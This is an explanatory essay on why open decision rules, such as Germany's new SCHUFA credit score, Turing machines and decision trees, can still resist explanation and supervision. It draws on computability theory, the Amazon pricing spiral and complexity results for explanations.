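# Why transparent algorithms can resist explanation, and what this means for human supervision

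## What transparency, interpretability and explanation mean

A transparent algorithm is a decision procedure that lets the person concerned inspect its complete rule, whether that is a formula, a program, a decision tree or the weights of a neural network. People often ask for transparency in systems that decide on loans, jobs or parole, and Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* counts it among the principles that AI ethics frameworks cite most often. Those who ask for it hope that people who can read a rule will understand it, and that people who understand it can supervise it, which means monitoring it with the knowledge and the power to correct, override or stop it. Neither is guaranteed, even for a credit score simple enough to calculate by hand.

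### A credit score anyone can add up

On 17 March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA began using a new score. Critics had long called its predecessor a black box, according to dpa-AFX's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* The new score is the sum of the points awarded for each of twelve facts about a person, and SCHUFA describes it as the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. The points below come from mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, without the intermediate bands. The invented applicant has never missed a payment, once repaid an instalment loan and has no mortgage. After twenty years at one address she moves, and four online shops make inquiries about her when she orders furniture on account.

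| Criterion | Most points available | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 264 | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Time at current address | 94 | 94 | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line, or none | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 117 | 117 | 117 |
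| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Instalment loan repaid | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Mortgage | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | **999** | **944** | **751** |

Suppose she now asks for a loan and the bank refuses. The table fully accounts for the 193-point fall in her score, with 94 points lost for the address and 99 for the inquiries. But the bank also weighs her income, which SCHUFA has no data on, so the table doesn't show whether the score was decisive. It also doesn't show why a new flat makes her a worse risk. SCHUFA's reason is that people who have lived only a short time at an address run into payment difficulties more often, but this describes recent movers as a group and doesn't explain her own risk.

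Zachary Lipton observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a refused applicant may want an explanation so that she can do better next time or contest a flawed premise. The points list offers some useful guidance for the first purpose, such as ordering less on account, and some frustrating guidance, such as staying put for twenty years. It helps her very little with the second, because it contains the premises but no evidence for them.

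The bureau has published its scoring rule, but some of the roughly 68 million people in its records, nearly every adult in the country, still have unanswered questions about their scores. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) draws on cases that German consumer advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. One person with more than 300,000 euros in readily available funds and no debts had a score of 695. Another asked what a flat had to do with anyone's finances, and a third could not tell which factors had lowered the score or how to raise it. The advisers wrote up especially striking cases, so these don't show how common such problems are, and some of the anger is about the switch from an old scale to a new one.

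### Transparent, interpretable, explained

An algorithm, such as long division, is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. People write some algorithms by hand. In machine learning, a learning algorithm instead uses many examples, each an input paired with the right output, to produce a trained model. The model is a second procedure that predicts the output for new inputs. Another rule may turn the prediction into an action, as when a spam filter discards every message with a spam score above some threshold.

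Trained models come in many forms. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. A decision tree applies one test at a time to the features, and each result leads to another test or to the final output. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it.

The SCHUFA score has the form of a linear model over yes-or-no features. Twenty years at the same address, for example, adds 94 points. If a bank applied a cut-off to the total, the result would be a perceptron, the simplest neural network. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes the original perceptron as returning one if the weighted sum passes a threshold and zero otherwise. A modern network has far more units, in many layers and of several types, but the resemblance is a reason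 not to classify models as clear or opaque by name alone.

An algorithm is transparent, in one sense, if people can inspect its rule. A model is interpretable if a person with ordinary limits of time and memory can follow how its inputs lead to its output. An explanation answers a person's question about a decision or a system. It is local if it covers one decision and global if it covers the system's behaviour on all inputs. It is faithful if it agrees with what the system computes.

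A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A network with billions of published weights is transparent but hardly interpretable. If a company keeps a three-line formula secret, its staff can interpret the formula, but it isn't transparent to anyone outside. A human loan officer explains decisions every day but offers no rule to read. Those explanations may not be faithful, since, as Lipton remarks, people may decide by one process and explain by another.

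Mittelstadt finds no broad agreement on what any of these words mean. He reserves "transparency" for information about how an organisation designs, tests and governs a system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) calls a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. That definition makes a transparent algorithm that nobody understands a contradiction in terms, so it settles in advance whether openness brings understanding. The narrower sense leaves that question to evidence. The paper's definition of explainability is still useful here, because it makes the clarity of an explanation depend on its audience. "Ninety-four points for the address" may satisfy a bank's auditor but leave the applicant no better informed.

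### How much of a model a person can follow

Lipton distinguishes three ways in which people may understand a model's mechanism. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The credit score meets this standard easily because it is short. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since with enough features or depth any of them can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A score with twelve thousand criteria would still use only addition, but it would be too long for an applicant to work through. A decision tree can have a vast number of branches while any single case follows a short path, so a person might check one decision in a minute without ever understanding the whole tree.

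Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. Most of the score's inputs meet this requirement, because they are familiar things such as credit cards. Lipton urges caution about the weights, which look just as plain, because each one depends on which other features the model includes. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The 94 points for a long-held address may likewise reflect something missing from the bureau's records, such as a steady income, and could shrink if the bureau added income to the model. The points therefore do not necessarily measure how much moving would reduce an applicant's reliability.

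Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, has a confusing name because it concerns the learning procedure rather than the finished rule. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee for deep networks. The points list includes neither the data nor the method used to produce it. Anyone can use the list to recompute a score, but not to judge whether the address would have received 40 points with a different sample of borrowers.

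### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is a lack of knowledge about a system. *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) summarizes the researcher Jenna Burrell's classification of opacity by source. Some opacity is deliberate, because owners want to protect a trade secret or stop people from gaming the system. Some comes from a lack of skill, since published code doesn't help people who can't read it. The rest comes from a mismatch between human-scale reasoning and models that have adjusted themselves to billions or trillions of examples. Legislators can end secrecy and schools can teach programming, but neither measure removes the mismatch.

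The new credit score has almost none of the mismatch, and it requires no skill beyond addition. The points themselves are no longer secret, but some related information still is. The list doesn't include any bank's cut-off, and companies can get additional credit data from the bureau on request, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). SCHUFA rejects the charge of opacity. The worry about gaming also has some basis. Lipton notes that American borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one input to the widely used FICO score, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. In Germany, some of the people in vzbv's cases feel forced to consider the score when choosing contracts.

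The score has almost none of the opacity that Burrell's scheme describes, yet people still find it baffling. Her categories cover obstacles to seeing how a system works. The person who asked about the flat could already see that the address counted, and wanted to know why it should.

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, from Digressions & Impressions, points out that Burrell did not define opacity. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had defined it earlier, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time exactly when that person does not yet know some "epistemically relevant" element of it. It is essentially opaque when the person's nature makes it impossible to know all such elements.

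On this definition, a system is opaque to a particular person, and it can stop being opaque to them. The new score was opaque to our applicant before she read the list. (In a survey early in 2026, 55.6 per cent of Germans said they had never retrieved their score, dpa-AFX reports.) Whether it is still opaque to her depends on which elements count as "relevant", and Humphreys lets that vary with the kind of process. If the relevant elements are just the steps of the sum, the score is no longer opaque to her, but if they include the evidence behind the points, it still is.

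A recent restatement on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) adds that the responsible person must be able to survey the steps in a timely manner. This time limit makes the condition much harder to meet for a bank employee with fifty applications to clear before lunch. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to the whole approach and argues that some opacity does not arise from any limitation of the person. If so, better training for supervisors would not remove that opacity.

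### The rule, the program and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others.

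The points list gives the applicant the first. She lacks the second, but would probably not need it unless the program departed from the rule. Such departures occur even in software that experts use daily. Creel cites scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, who found coding errors that their field had overlooked by comparing the results of two standard packages that compute the same function. A bureau's program could likewise miscount the age of a bank contract after two banks merge, and the published list would look the same.

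One complainant in vzbv's collection needed run transparency. This person disputed the recorded age of a home address, on which up to 94 points depend. The bureau would correct it only in return for an official certificate, which the complainant would have to pay for, and by the complainant's account it did not disclose where the data came from. Knowing the rule cannot expose a wrong entry in the record, and the complainant could dispute this one only by knowing when the move took place.

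Creel also criticizes both Lipton and Humphreys. Being able to trace the route from one input to one output does not make the whole system transparent. If it did, a program would qualify because of a single path that ends immediately in an error message. The real obstacles are a system's size and the interactions among its parts, not speed, which Humphreys mentions, since every computer calculation runs too fast to watch and people can study the logs afterwards. A person who had the weights of a small network could trace each unit's response to a picture and still not know why the network classifies it correctly. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with networks whose developers publish the weights.

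### From openness to supervision

Because customer and bank now see the same score, SCHUFA promises, they can talk "on an equal footing". That covers a good deal of ground in one stride. Written out in full and carried on to supervision, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The people concerned can read the rule.
2. So they can know how the system will behave.
3. So they can explain its decisions.
4. So a person can recognise a wrong decision.
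5. So a person can supervise the system.

Reading an algorithm's code does not always reveal how it will behave, and someone who knows how it behaves may still be unable to explain its results. Anyone can use a twelve-line sum to compute the score for any record. But a large program may accept infinitely many inputs, and in some cases nobody can predict its output without running it. Someone may be able to run a network on any input, and so know its behaviour case by case, yet be unable to give a reason for any of its results.

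The complainant with 300,000 euros shows how the third inference can fail. Twelve lines of arithmetic account for every point of the 695 score, but they don't establish how likely this person is to pay the next bill, which determines whether the score is wrong. The last inference can fail because a bank employee may see that a customer's score is wrong but have no authority to overrule it. Authority is one of several conditions for effective oversight that have little to do with understanding the rule.

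Supervision can still be possible when one step fails. An employee who had seen that customer's bank statements might well have doubted the 695 without knowing any of the points list. But an algorithm's openness does not guarantee that people can supervise it, and a supervisor who relied on that inference would need another way to tell good decisions from bad ones.

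## Why reading the code does not tell you what it will do

Anyone with the SCHUFA points list can work out the score for any record. But some programs are just as open and much shorter, and mathematicians who know every line still can't predict what they will do.

### What no code checker can do

Some programs finish and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards from zero and stops only when it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to decide, given the text of any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. No program can do this correctly in every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work.

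Suppose a program, H, could always determine correctly whether any given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it. H is wrong about D, so no program can make this determination correctly for every program.

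An auditor usually wants to know more than whether a program stops, such as whether it ever refuses an applicant or always agrees with last year's version. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers all questions of this sort. Here, a program's behaviour means which inputs it stops on and what it outputs for each of them. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has such a property.

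The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that a method for the new problem would also solve the old one. Suppose a program R could determine from any program's code whether that program refuses at least one applicant. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, someone could write a program Q that, for every application, runs P on x, ignores the result, and then refuses the applicant. Q refuses everyone if P stops on x, and no one if P runs forever. Applying R to Q's code would therefore show whether P stops on x. Since no program can determine that for every P and x, R can't exist.

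The same construction works for every property the theorem covers. If a program that never stops on any input lacks the property, we replace the blanket refusal with a program that has it. If the program that never stops has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property instead, because anyone who can detect one can detect the other by reversing the answers.

The theorem means that nobody can build a general checker that reads any program's code and always determines whether it has a given behaviour. This applies to future AI systems too, since they would also be programs. A checker can still succeed on some programs and return no answer on others, and complete methods can exist for restricted classes of programs. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the text of the code, such as whether the word "age" occurs in it. It also doesn't cover questions with a time limit, because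 anyone can find out whether a program stops on x within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Nor does the theorem identify any particular program that is hard to predict, but there are known examples, and they are tiny.

### Two programs that fit in a table

A Turing machine is a simple program that works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every moment it is in one of a few states. The state and the symbol in the current cell determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which state comes next. The table below gives the complete rules for two such machines, taken from BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* and *Antihydra* pages. The entry 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to state B". Both machines start in state A on a tape of zeros.

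| State | Five-state machine, on 0 | Five-state machine, on 1 | Antihydra, on 0 | Antihydra, on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC | 1RB | 1RA |
| B | 1RC | 1RB | 0LC | 1LE |
| C | 1RD | 0LE | 1LD | 1LC |
| D | 1LA | 1LD | 1LA | 0LB |
| E | 1R, stop | 0LA | 1LF | 1RE |
| F | | | stop | 0RA |

The five-state machine stops after 47,176,870 steps. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found it in 1989 and simulated it until it stopped. They suspected it was a busy beaver, the machine that runs longest among all machines of its size that eventually stop, but other five-state machines were still running and nobody knew whether one of them might stop later. Researchers ruled that out in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which enumerates 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one stops. Coq, a program that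 checks mathematical proofs step by step, verified the result. Anyone can now find out whether a five-state machine started on a blank tape will ever stop by running it for 47,176,870 steps, because a machine that hasn't stopped by then never will.

The machine's behavior over all those steps is surprisingly orderly. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, describes a result that the mathematician Pascal Michel proved in 1993. The ten table entries amount to a procedure that starts with x = 0 and repeatedly divides x by 3 to find the remainder. If the remainder is 0, the new x is (5x + 18)/3, if it is 1, the new x is (5x + 22)/3, and if it is 2, the machine stops. The values run 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on, until the fifteenth, 12,284, leaves a remainder of 2. Nothing in the table looks like division by 3, so a reader of the code had to discover the procedure and then still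 had to do the arithmetic.

Antihydra has one more state. Its behaviour also reduces to arithmetic, which resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about halving even numbers and tripling odd ones. The arithmetic starts with x = 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if x is even or subtracts 1 if x is odd, then increases x by half, rounded down. The machine stops if the counter ever reaches −1. The first values of x are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and 60, which take the counter to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7 and 9.

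No one knows whether Antihydra ever stops. Researchers have followed the procedure for more than 270 billion rounds, and by then the counter was above 137 billion. If odd and even numbers kept turning up like heads and tails, the probability of the counter falling from there to −1 would start with more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point. But x follows a fixed rule, and no one has proved that the rule never produces the enormous run of odd numbers that would stop the machine. Simulation could in principle prove that Antihydra stops, but it can't prove that the machine runs forever.

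The question of whether Antihydra stops may not stay open for long, because AI systems have recently solved problems that looked harder. BusyBeaverWiki still listed Antihydra as unsolved on 29 October 2026. On 21 November it also listed the six-state busy beaver value as unsolved, and nobody can determine that value without settling Antihydra. According to BusyBeaverWiki's community newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), the list of unresolved six-state machines shrank from 964 to 797 in September, in large part because of AI solvers. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system found and proved exact arithmetic descriptions of eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before. The system found the patterns by working from recordings of the machines' runs, not from their rule tables. These descriptions are the sort of high-level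 account that a reader of code hopes for, but nobody yet knows whether the eleven machines stop.

Mathematicians did learn in November 2026 whether one set of programs would ever stop. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) presents, among other machines, one with 5,372 states that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, is false. It tests an equivalent inequality for one whole number after another and stops at the first failure. By September 2026 Joseph Shunia had a machine for the same hypothesis with 120 states, or 240 table entries. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis, so these machines run forever. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just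 solved math's most famous problem*. For the ten years before the proof, anyone could read the larger machine's complete rule without being able to tell whether it would stop.

### Programs that always stop

Banks do not run programs like Antihydra. A credit-scoring program accepts a limited number of possible inputs and always produces a score, so Rice's theorem does not rule out checking its behavior. An auditor who wants to know whether it ever refuses anyone over sixty can run it on every possible record and check the results. The theorem alone therefore can't show that any deployed decision system is unpredictable.

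A program can have too many possible input records to check them all. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, different records. A person checking one record a second without a break would need 34 years, while a computer checking a million a second would finish in about 18 minutes. But each further input doubles the work, so with sixty inputs the same computer would need more than 36,000 years. Even a black-and-white picture of eight by eight pixels has sixty-four inputs.

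It isn't always necessary to run every case, though. Suppose the auditor asks whether anyone who gets no points for time at an address can score above 910. The other eleven SCHUFA criteria give at most 905 points in total, so a single subtraction shows that no such record can. This shortcut works because the score is a sum, and each criterion adds its points regardless of the others. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, also uses a program's structure where it can, but there may be little structure to use when the program's conditions depend on one another in irregular ways.

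It is also less clear than it used to be how much work a large number of cases requires. The exponential time hypothesis held that for some problems a computer can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof by one of their AI models. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that the result is still theoretical but opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing. So a question that covers a billion billion cases may still be answerable. But a person who has read the code and found no shortcut in it knows the program's behaviour only on the cases somebody has run.

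### What a disclosed program leaves out

Campaigners and legislators who want open decision systems often ask for the source code, the text that programmers write. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue that disclosing it is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. One reason they give is that even experts are poor at predicting a program's behaviour from its code. The tiny machines above are an extreme example of this. Their other arguments would apply even if a reader understood the code perfectly.

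The code for a visa lottery can show that every applicant has the same chance. But a second run would draw different winners, so the code cannot show whether the announced winners came from the draw or from an official's private list. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that the agency ran that version. Code reveals even less about what a machine learning system will do. The designers usually choose only the features and the possible classes, as Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) note in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, and training produces the decision rule. An agency that published only its own code would disclose how it trains a model but not the model itself.

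Disclosure can also do harm. Kroll and colleagues warn that it might reveal private information, and that tax cheats could use the rules for selecting audits to avoid being audited. They prefer to design systems so that outsiders can check particular properties without seeing everything. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that such technical tools can't guarantee the absence of bias either, since its causes often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. That seems right, and it is at least as strong an objection to relying on disclosure. A hiring program that never mentions sex may still prefer men if it learned from past decisions that favored them.

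Source code is still useful to a supervisor. Someone who finds a line that subtracts points for a postcode has learned something important from that line alone. But reading code is a poor way to establish that a program never has some effect, which is often what a supervisor needs to know.

### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

Two rules that are each trivial to read can together produce a result that neither rule's owner expected. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on developmental biology, on Amazon. Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

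Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies from 8 to 18 April and worked out the sellers' rules from them. According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), one seller, bordeebook, repeatedly set its price at 1.27059 times its rival's, and the other, profnath, at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Each rule has a plausible purpose. Profnath's slightly undercuts the competition. Bordeebook's might suit a seller with a better reputation, or one with no copy in stock who would have to buy the rival's first.

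If a human rival had left a copy at $40, bordeebook's program would have set its price at $50.82 and kept it there. But with profnath's program as the rival, there was no price at which it would stop. Each round raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent (1.27059 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268). At that rate, a price of $100 passes $1,000 in ten rounds and reaches about $23.4 million in 52. When the cheaper new copy cost $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule priced the other at about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds would raise that to $23.7 million, which fits roughly one round a day over the ten days Eisen watched.

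Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this by multiplying their two factors, because prices climb whenever the product is greater than one. Since profnath's factor was 0.9983, any markup above about 0.17 per cent by the other seller would eventually have pushed prices up. But neither program contained the product. Each seller could read its own rule and see the other's current price, and even a complete understanding of one rule was not enough to tell whether prices would settle. A supervisor at either shop would have needed the competitor's code too, and in a market with hundreds of such programs, they would have needed the code for all of them.

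The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Profnath then noticed and lowered its price, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Noticing the problem required only a glance at the listing.

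## Explanation questions that are too hard to compute

A supervisor who can freely run a decision system on any record can find out what it does in any given case. But another run does little to explain why an applicant was refused, because an explanation usually covers many cases at once. For example, "Your work history is too short, and nothing else on the form could have made up for it" is a claim about everything else that could have been on the form. The supervisor has the complete rule, so she can in principle test this claim, but she may not have enough computing time to do so.

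Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how long different explanations of a model's decisions take to compute. They imagine a journal that lets software reject papers. A rejected author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got her paper accepted. She might instead learn that the software rejects every paper over ten pages in a small font, whatever its content, or that it accepts only one in twenty papers that never cite the journal. An author could reasonably want any of these explanations, but some take far longer to compute than others.

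### Four questions about a scorecard

A scorecard might give 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings, 2 for a guarantor, 1 for a long-held address and 1 for a landline, and approve anyone with at least 5. An applicant with all five features scores 9. Barceló and colleagues define four questions that apply to her case. In their setting, every feature and the decision itself are yes or no.

The minimum change is the smallest number of features that would have to flip to reverse the decision. For this applicant it is two, because losing any one feature leaves her with at least 6 points, while losing both the job and the savings leaves her with 4.

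A sufficient reason is a set of her features that guarantees the decision whatever her other features are. To check a set, we assume that all her other features take their least favorable values. Job and savings pass this check because they are worth 5 points on their own, while savings and guarantor fail with 4.

A smallest sufficient reason has as few features as possible. No single feature is worth 5 points, so job and savings together form a smallest reason, as do job and guarantor. Savings, guarantor and address also suffice together. This reason is irreducible, because it fails if we drop any of the three features, but it isn't smallest, because two features can be enough. Computing time depends heavily on whether we look for an irreducible reason or a smallest one.

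Counting completions means fixing some features and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval. With nothing fixed, 16 of the 32 possible applicants pass. Among the 16 with a steady job, 13 pass, and among the 16 without one, only 3 do. These two counts are arguably a better measure of how much the job matters than the 3 points it is worth. But they treat every combination as equally common, and in real life people with steady jobs are more likely to have savings.

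### What makes a question hard

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a school timetable without clashes may be very hard to find but is quick to check. coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a certificate.

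The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many clash-free timetables exist. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class.

Barceló and colleagues classify the four questions for three kinds of model. One kind, a tree-like diagram, is a decision tree whose branches can merge and where no path tests the same feature twice.

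| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The scorecard shows why three of the questions are easy for linear classifiers. To find a smallest reason or a smallest change, we sort the applicant's features by how much each contributes to the decision and take them from the top until we have enough.

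Counting the applicants who pass can be harder. Sixteen of the 32 pass because the pass mark is exactly halfway. Reversing all of an applicant's answers turns a total of t into 9 − t, so exactly one applicant in each such pair passes. If the card required 6 points, this argument would fail, and someone would have to go through the list to find that 11 pass. Each further feature doubles the list, so with sixty features nobody could go through all the possible applicants.

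A program can count these combinations without going through them one by one, though. Totals on the small card only run from 0 to 9, so the program can add one feature at a time and keep a tally of how many combinations produce each total. The final tally for totals 0 to 9 is 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1, so 16 combinations reach at least 5 points. A sixty-feature card whose totals stay below 1,000, as those of the SCHUFA score do, needs at most 1,000 entries per feature, or about 60,000 small updates. Barceló and colleagues prove that a fast count is always possible for linear models with small whole-number points.

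This method becomes impractical when the points have many digits. If the points are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination has its own total, and the tally is as long as the list of applicants. That card has its own shortcut, but no known shortcut works for all such cards. Trained models often have weights with many decimal places, and an exact count for arbitrary weights is #P-complete. Even then, a program can quickly approximate the count for a linear model to any reasonable precision. The #P in the linear column is therefore a weak reason to call linear models hard to explain, since a bank rarely needs to know the exact number of hypothetical customers it would approve.

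The difficulty with neural networks is more basic, because they can compute any logical formula. Take a unit that adds up n inputs, each 0 or 1, subtracts n − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. It outputs 1 only if every input is 1, so it computes "and". A unit that computes 1 − x computes "not". Enough of these units can be combined into a network that accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy a given formula. Deciding whether some input satisfies a formula is the original NP-complete problem, so deciding whether a network accepts some input is at least as hard.

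The other entries for networks follow the same pattern. One counterexample refutes a proposed sufficient reason, but confirming the reason may require showing that no completion is a counterexample. To find a smallest reason, a program must search through sets of features and test each set against all its completions, and this nested test adds the extra layer in Σ₂ᵖ. Under standard assumptions, even an approximate count cannot be computed efficiently for networks in general.

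These results support the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models. They don't support ranking trees against linear models, because each is easier for one of the questions. The results also measure how much work a computer must do, rather than how much a person must do. A tree with a million leaves has easy entries in three of the four rows, even though nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

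### Tree paths with idle tests

The NP-complete entry for tree-like diagrams also applies to plain decision trees, which is surprising given their reputation. The statistician Leo Breiman once gave trees an "A+" for interpretability. Each decision seems to come with its own explanation, since anyone can read the tests on the path the case followed.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) shows that a tree's path can be a misleading explanation even with only two features. Suppose a tree first tests whether an applicant owns a home and approves her if she does. If she doesn't, the tree approves her only if she has a steady income. An applicant with a steady income and no home follows the path "no home, steady income, approved". But her income alone decides her case, because the tree approves everyone with a steady income, homeowner or not. Read as an explanation,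 the path suggests that not owning a home helped her get approved.

Testing income first would only move the problem to homeowners without an income. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some rules every tree has this problem. For example, suppose a rule approves anyone who has at least one of m features. Whichever feature the tree tests first, it can approve applicants who have that feature, but it must test the others on the remaining features. Some path must therefore run through all m tests and end in approval on the last one. With twenty features, the applicant on that path gets an explanation with twenty parts, nineteen of which are unnecessary.

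Trees trained on real data have the same defect. In the 2020 experiments, Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets with two programs, one from the company Interpretable AI. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in that company's trees included at least one unnecessary test, compared with 46.9 per cent in the other program's trees. In some trees the figure was above 85 per cent. A tiny tree for a textbook dataset about when to play tennis tests humidity and then the outlook, although its prediction for an overcast sky is the same at any humidity.

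Researchers have also designed methods that look for the smallest accurate tree, partly to make trees easier to understand. In published examples of these "optimal sparse" trees, Izza and colleagues found unnecessary tests on between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths. One path had five tests when two would have been enough.

How much harm this does depends on the reader. The full path is still a sufficient reason, and an auditor may not mind one redundant test out of six. But an applicant who wants to know what counted in her favour could easily draw the wrong conclusion from that test, and a doctor might focus on a symptom that made no difference.

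Removing idle tests is easy. A program drops one feature from the path and checks whether the remaining features still block every route through the tree to a different outcome. If they do, the feature stays out. Otherwise, the program puts it back. After the program tries each feature once, the features that remain form an irreducible reason. In the 2020 experiments, this took well under a second per tree on average.

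Finding a smallest reason is the hard version. Imagine a tree that approves people who have both a job and savings, or both a guarantor and collateral. An applicant has everything except savings, and her path tests all four features. Four other paths lead to refusal, and a sufficient reason must block every one of them:

| Path to refusal | Her features that block it |
|---|---|
| No job, no guarantor | Job or guarantor |
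| No job, guarantor, no collateral | Job or collateral |
| Job, no savings, no guarantor | Guarantor |
| Job, no savings, guarantor, no collateral | Collateral |

Guarantor and collateral together block all four, so they suffice. Here the choice is obvious, but in a tree with thousands of refusing paths, each of which several features could block, a program must find the smallest set of features that blocks every path. Dropping features one at a time won't reliably find that set, because the result depends on the order. On the scorecard, an unlucky order leaves savings, guarantor and address.

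An irreducible reason of moderate length would probably be enough for most people who ask about a decision, so the NP-completeness of finding the smallest one is less of a problem for decision trees than it first appears. But it does mean that a short path through a published tree doesn't guarantee a short or relevant explanation, and that someone has to compute a better one.

### Rules that overlap and models that vote

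Organisations also write decision rules as lists of conditions, which look even simpler than trees. In a decision set, a person receives an outcome such as refusal if any rule applies, and everyone else receives the default. In a decision list, the first rule that applies determines the outcome. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) analyse both alongside trees and find that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets and lists than for trees.

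Suppose an applicant meets all three conditions of a rule that says "refuse". Those conditions are a sufficient reason for the refusal, and they are easy to identify. Finding out whether two of them would have been enough means checking whether everyone who meets those two would be refused under one of the other rules. One rule might apply to people with savings and another to people without. With hundreds of overlapping rules, this becomes as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true in every case. For decision sets and lists, even an irreducible reason, one with no condition that could be dropped, is therefore hard to find in general, whereas for a single tree it is easy.

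Combining models has a similar effect. An ensemble is a group of models that vote on each case, and developers often use ensembles because they predict better than a single model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ensemble of decision trees is as hard to explain as a neural network on all four questions in the table above. The questions stay hard even when every tree has a fixed, tiny size.

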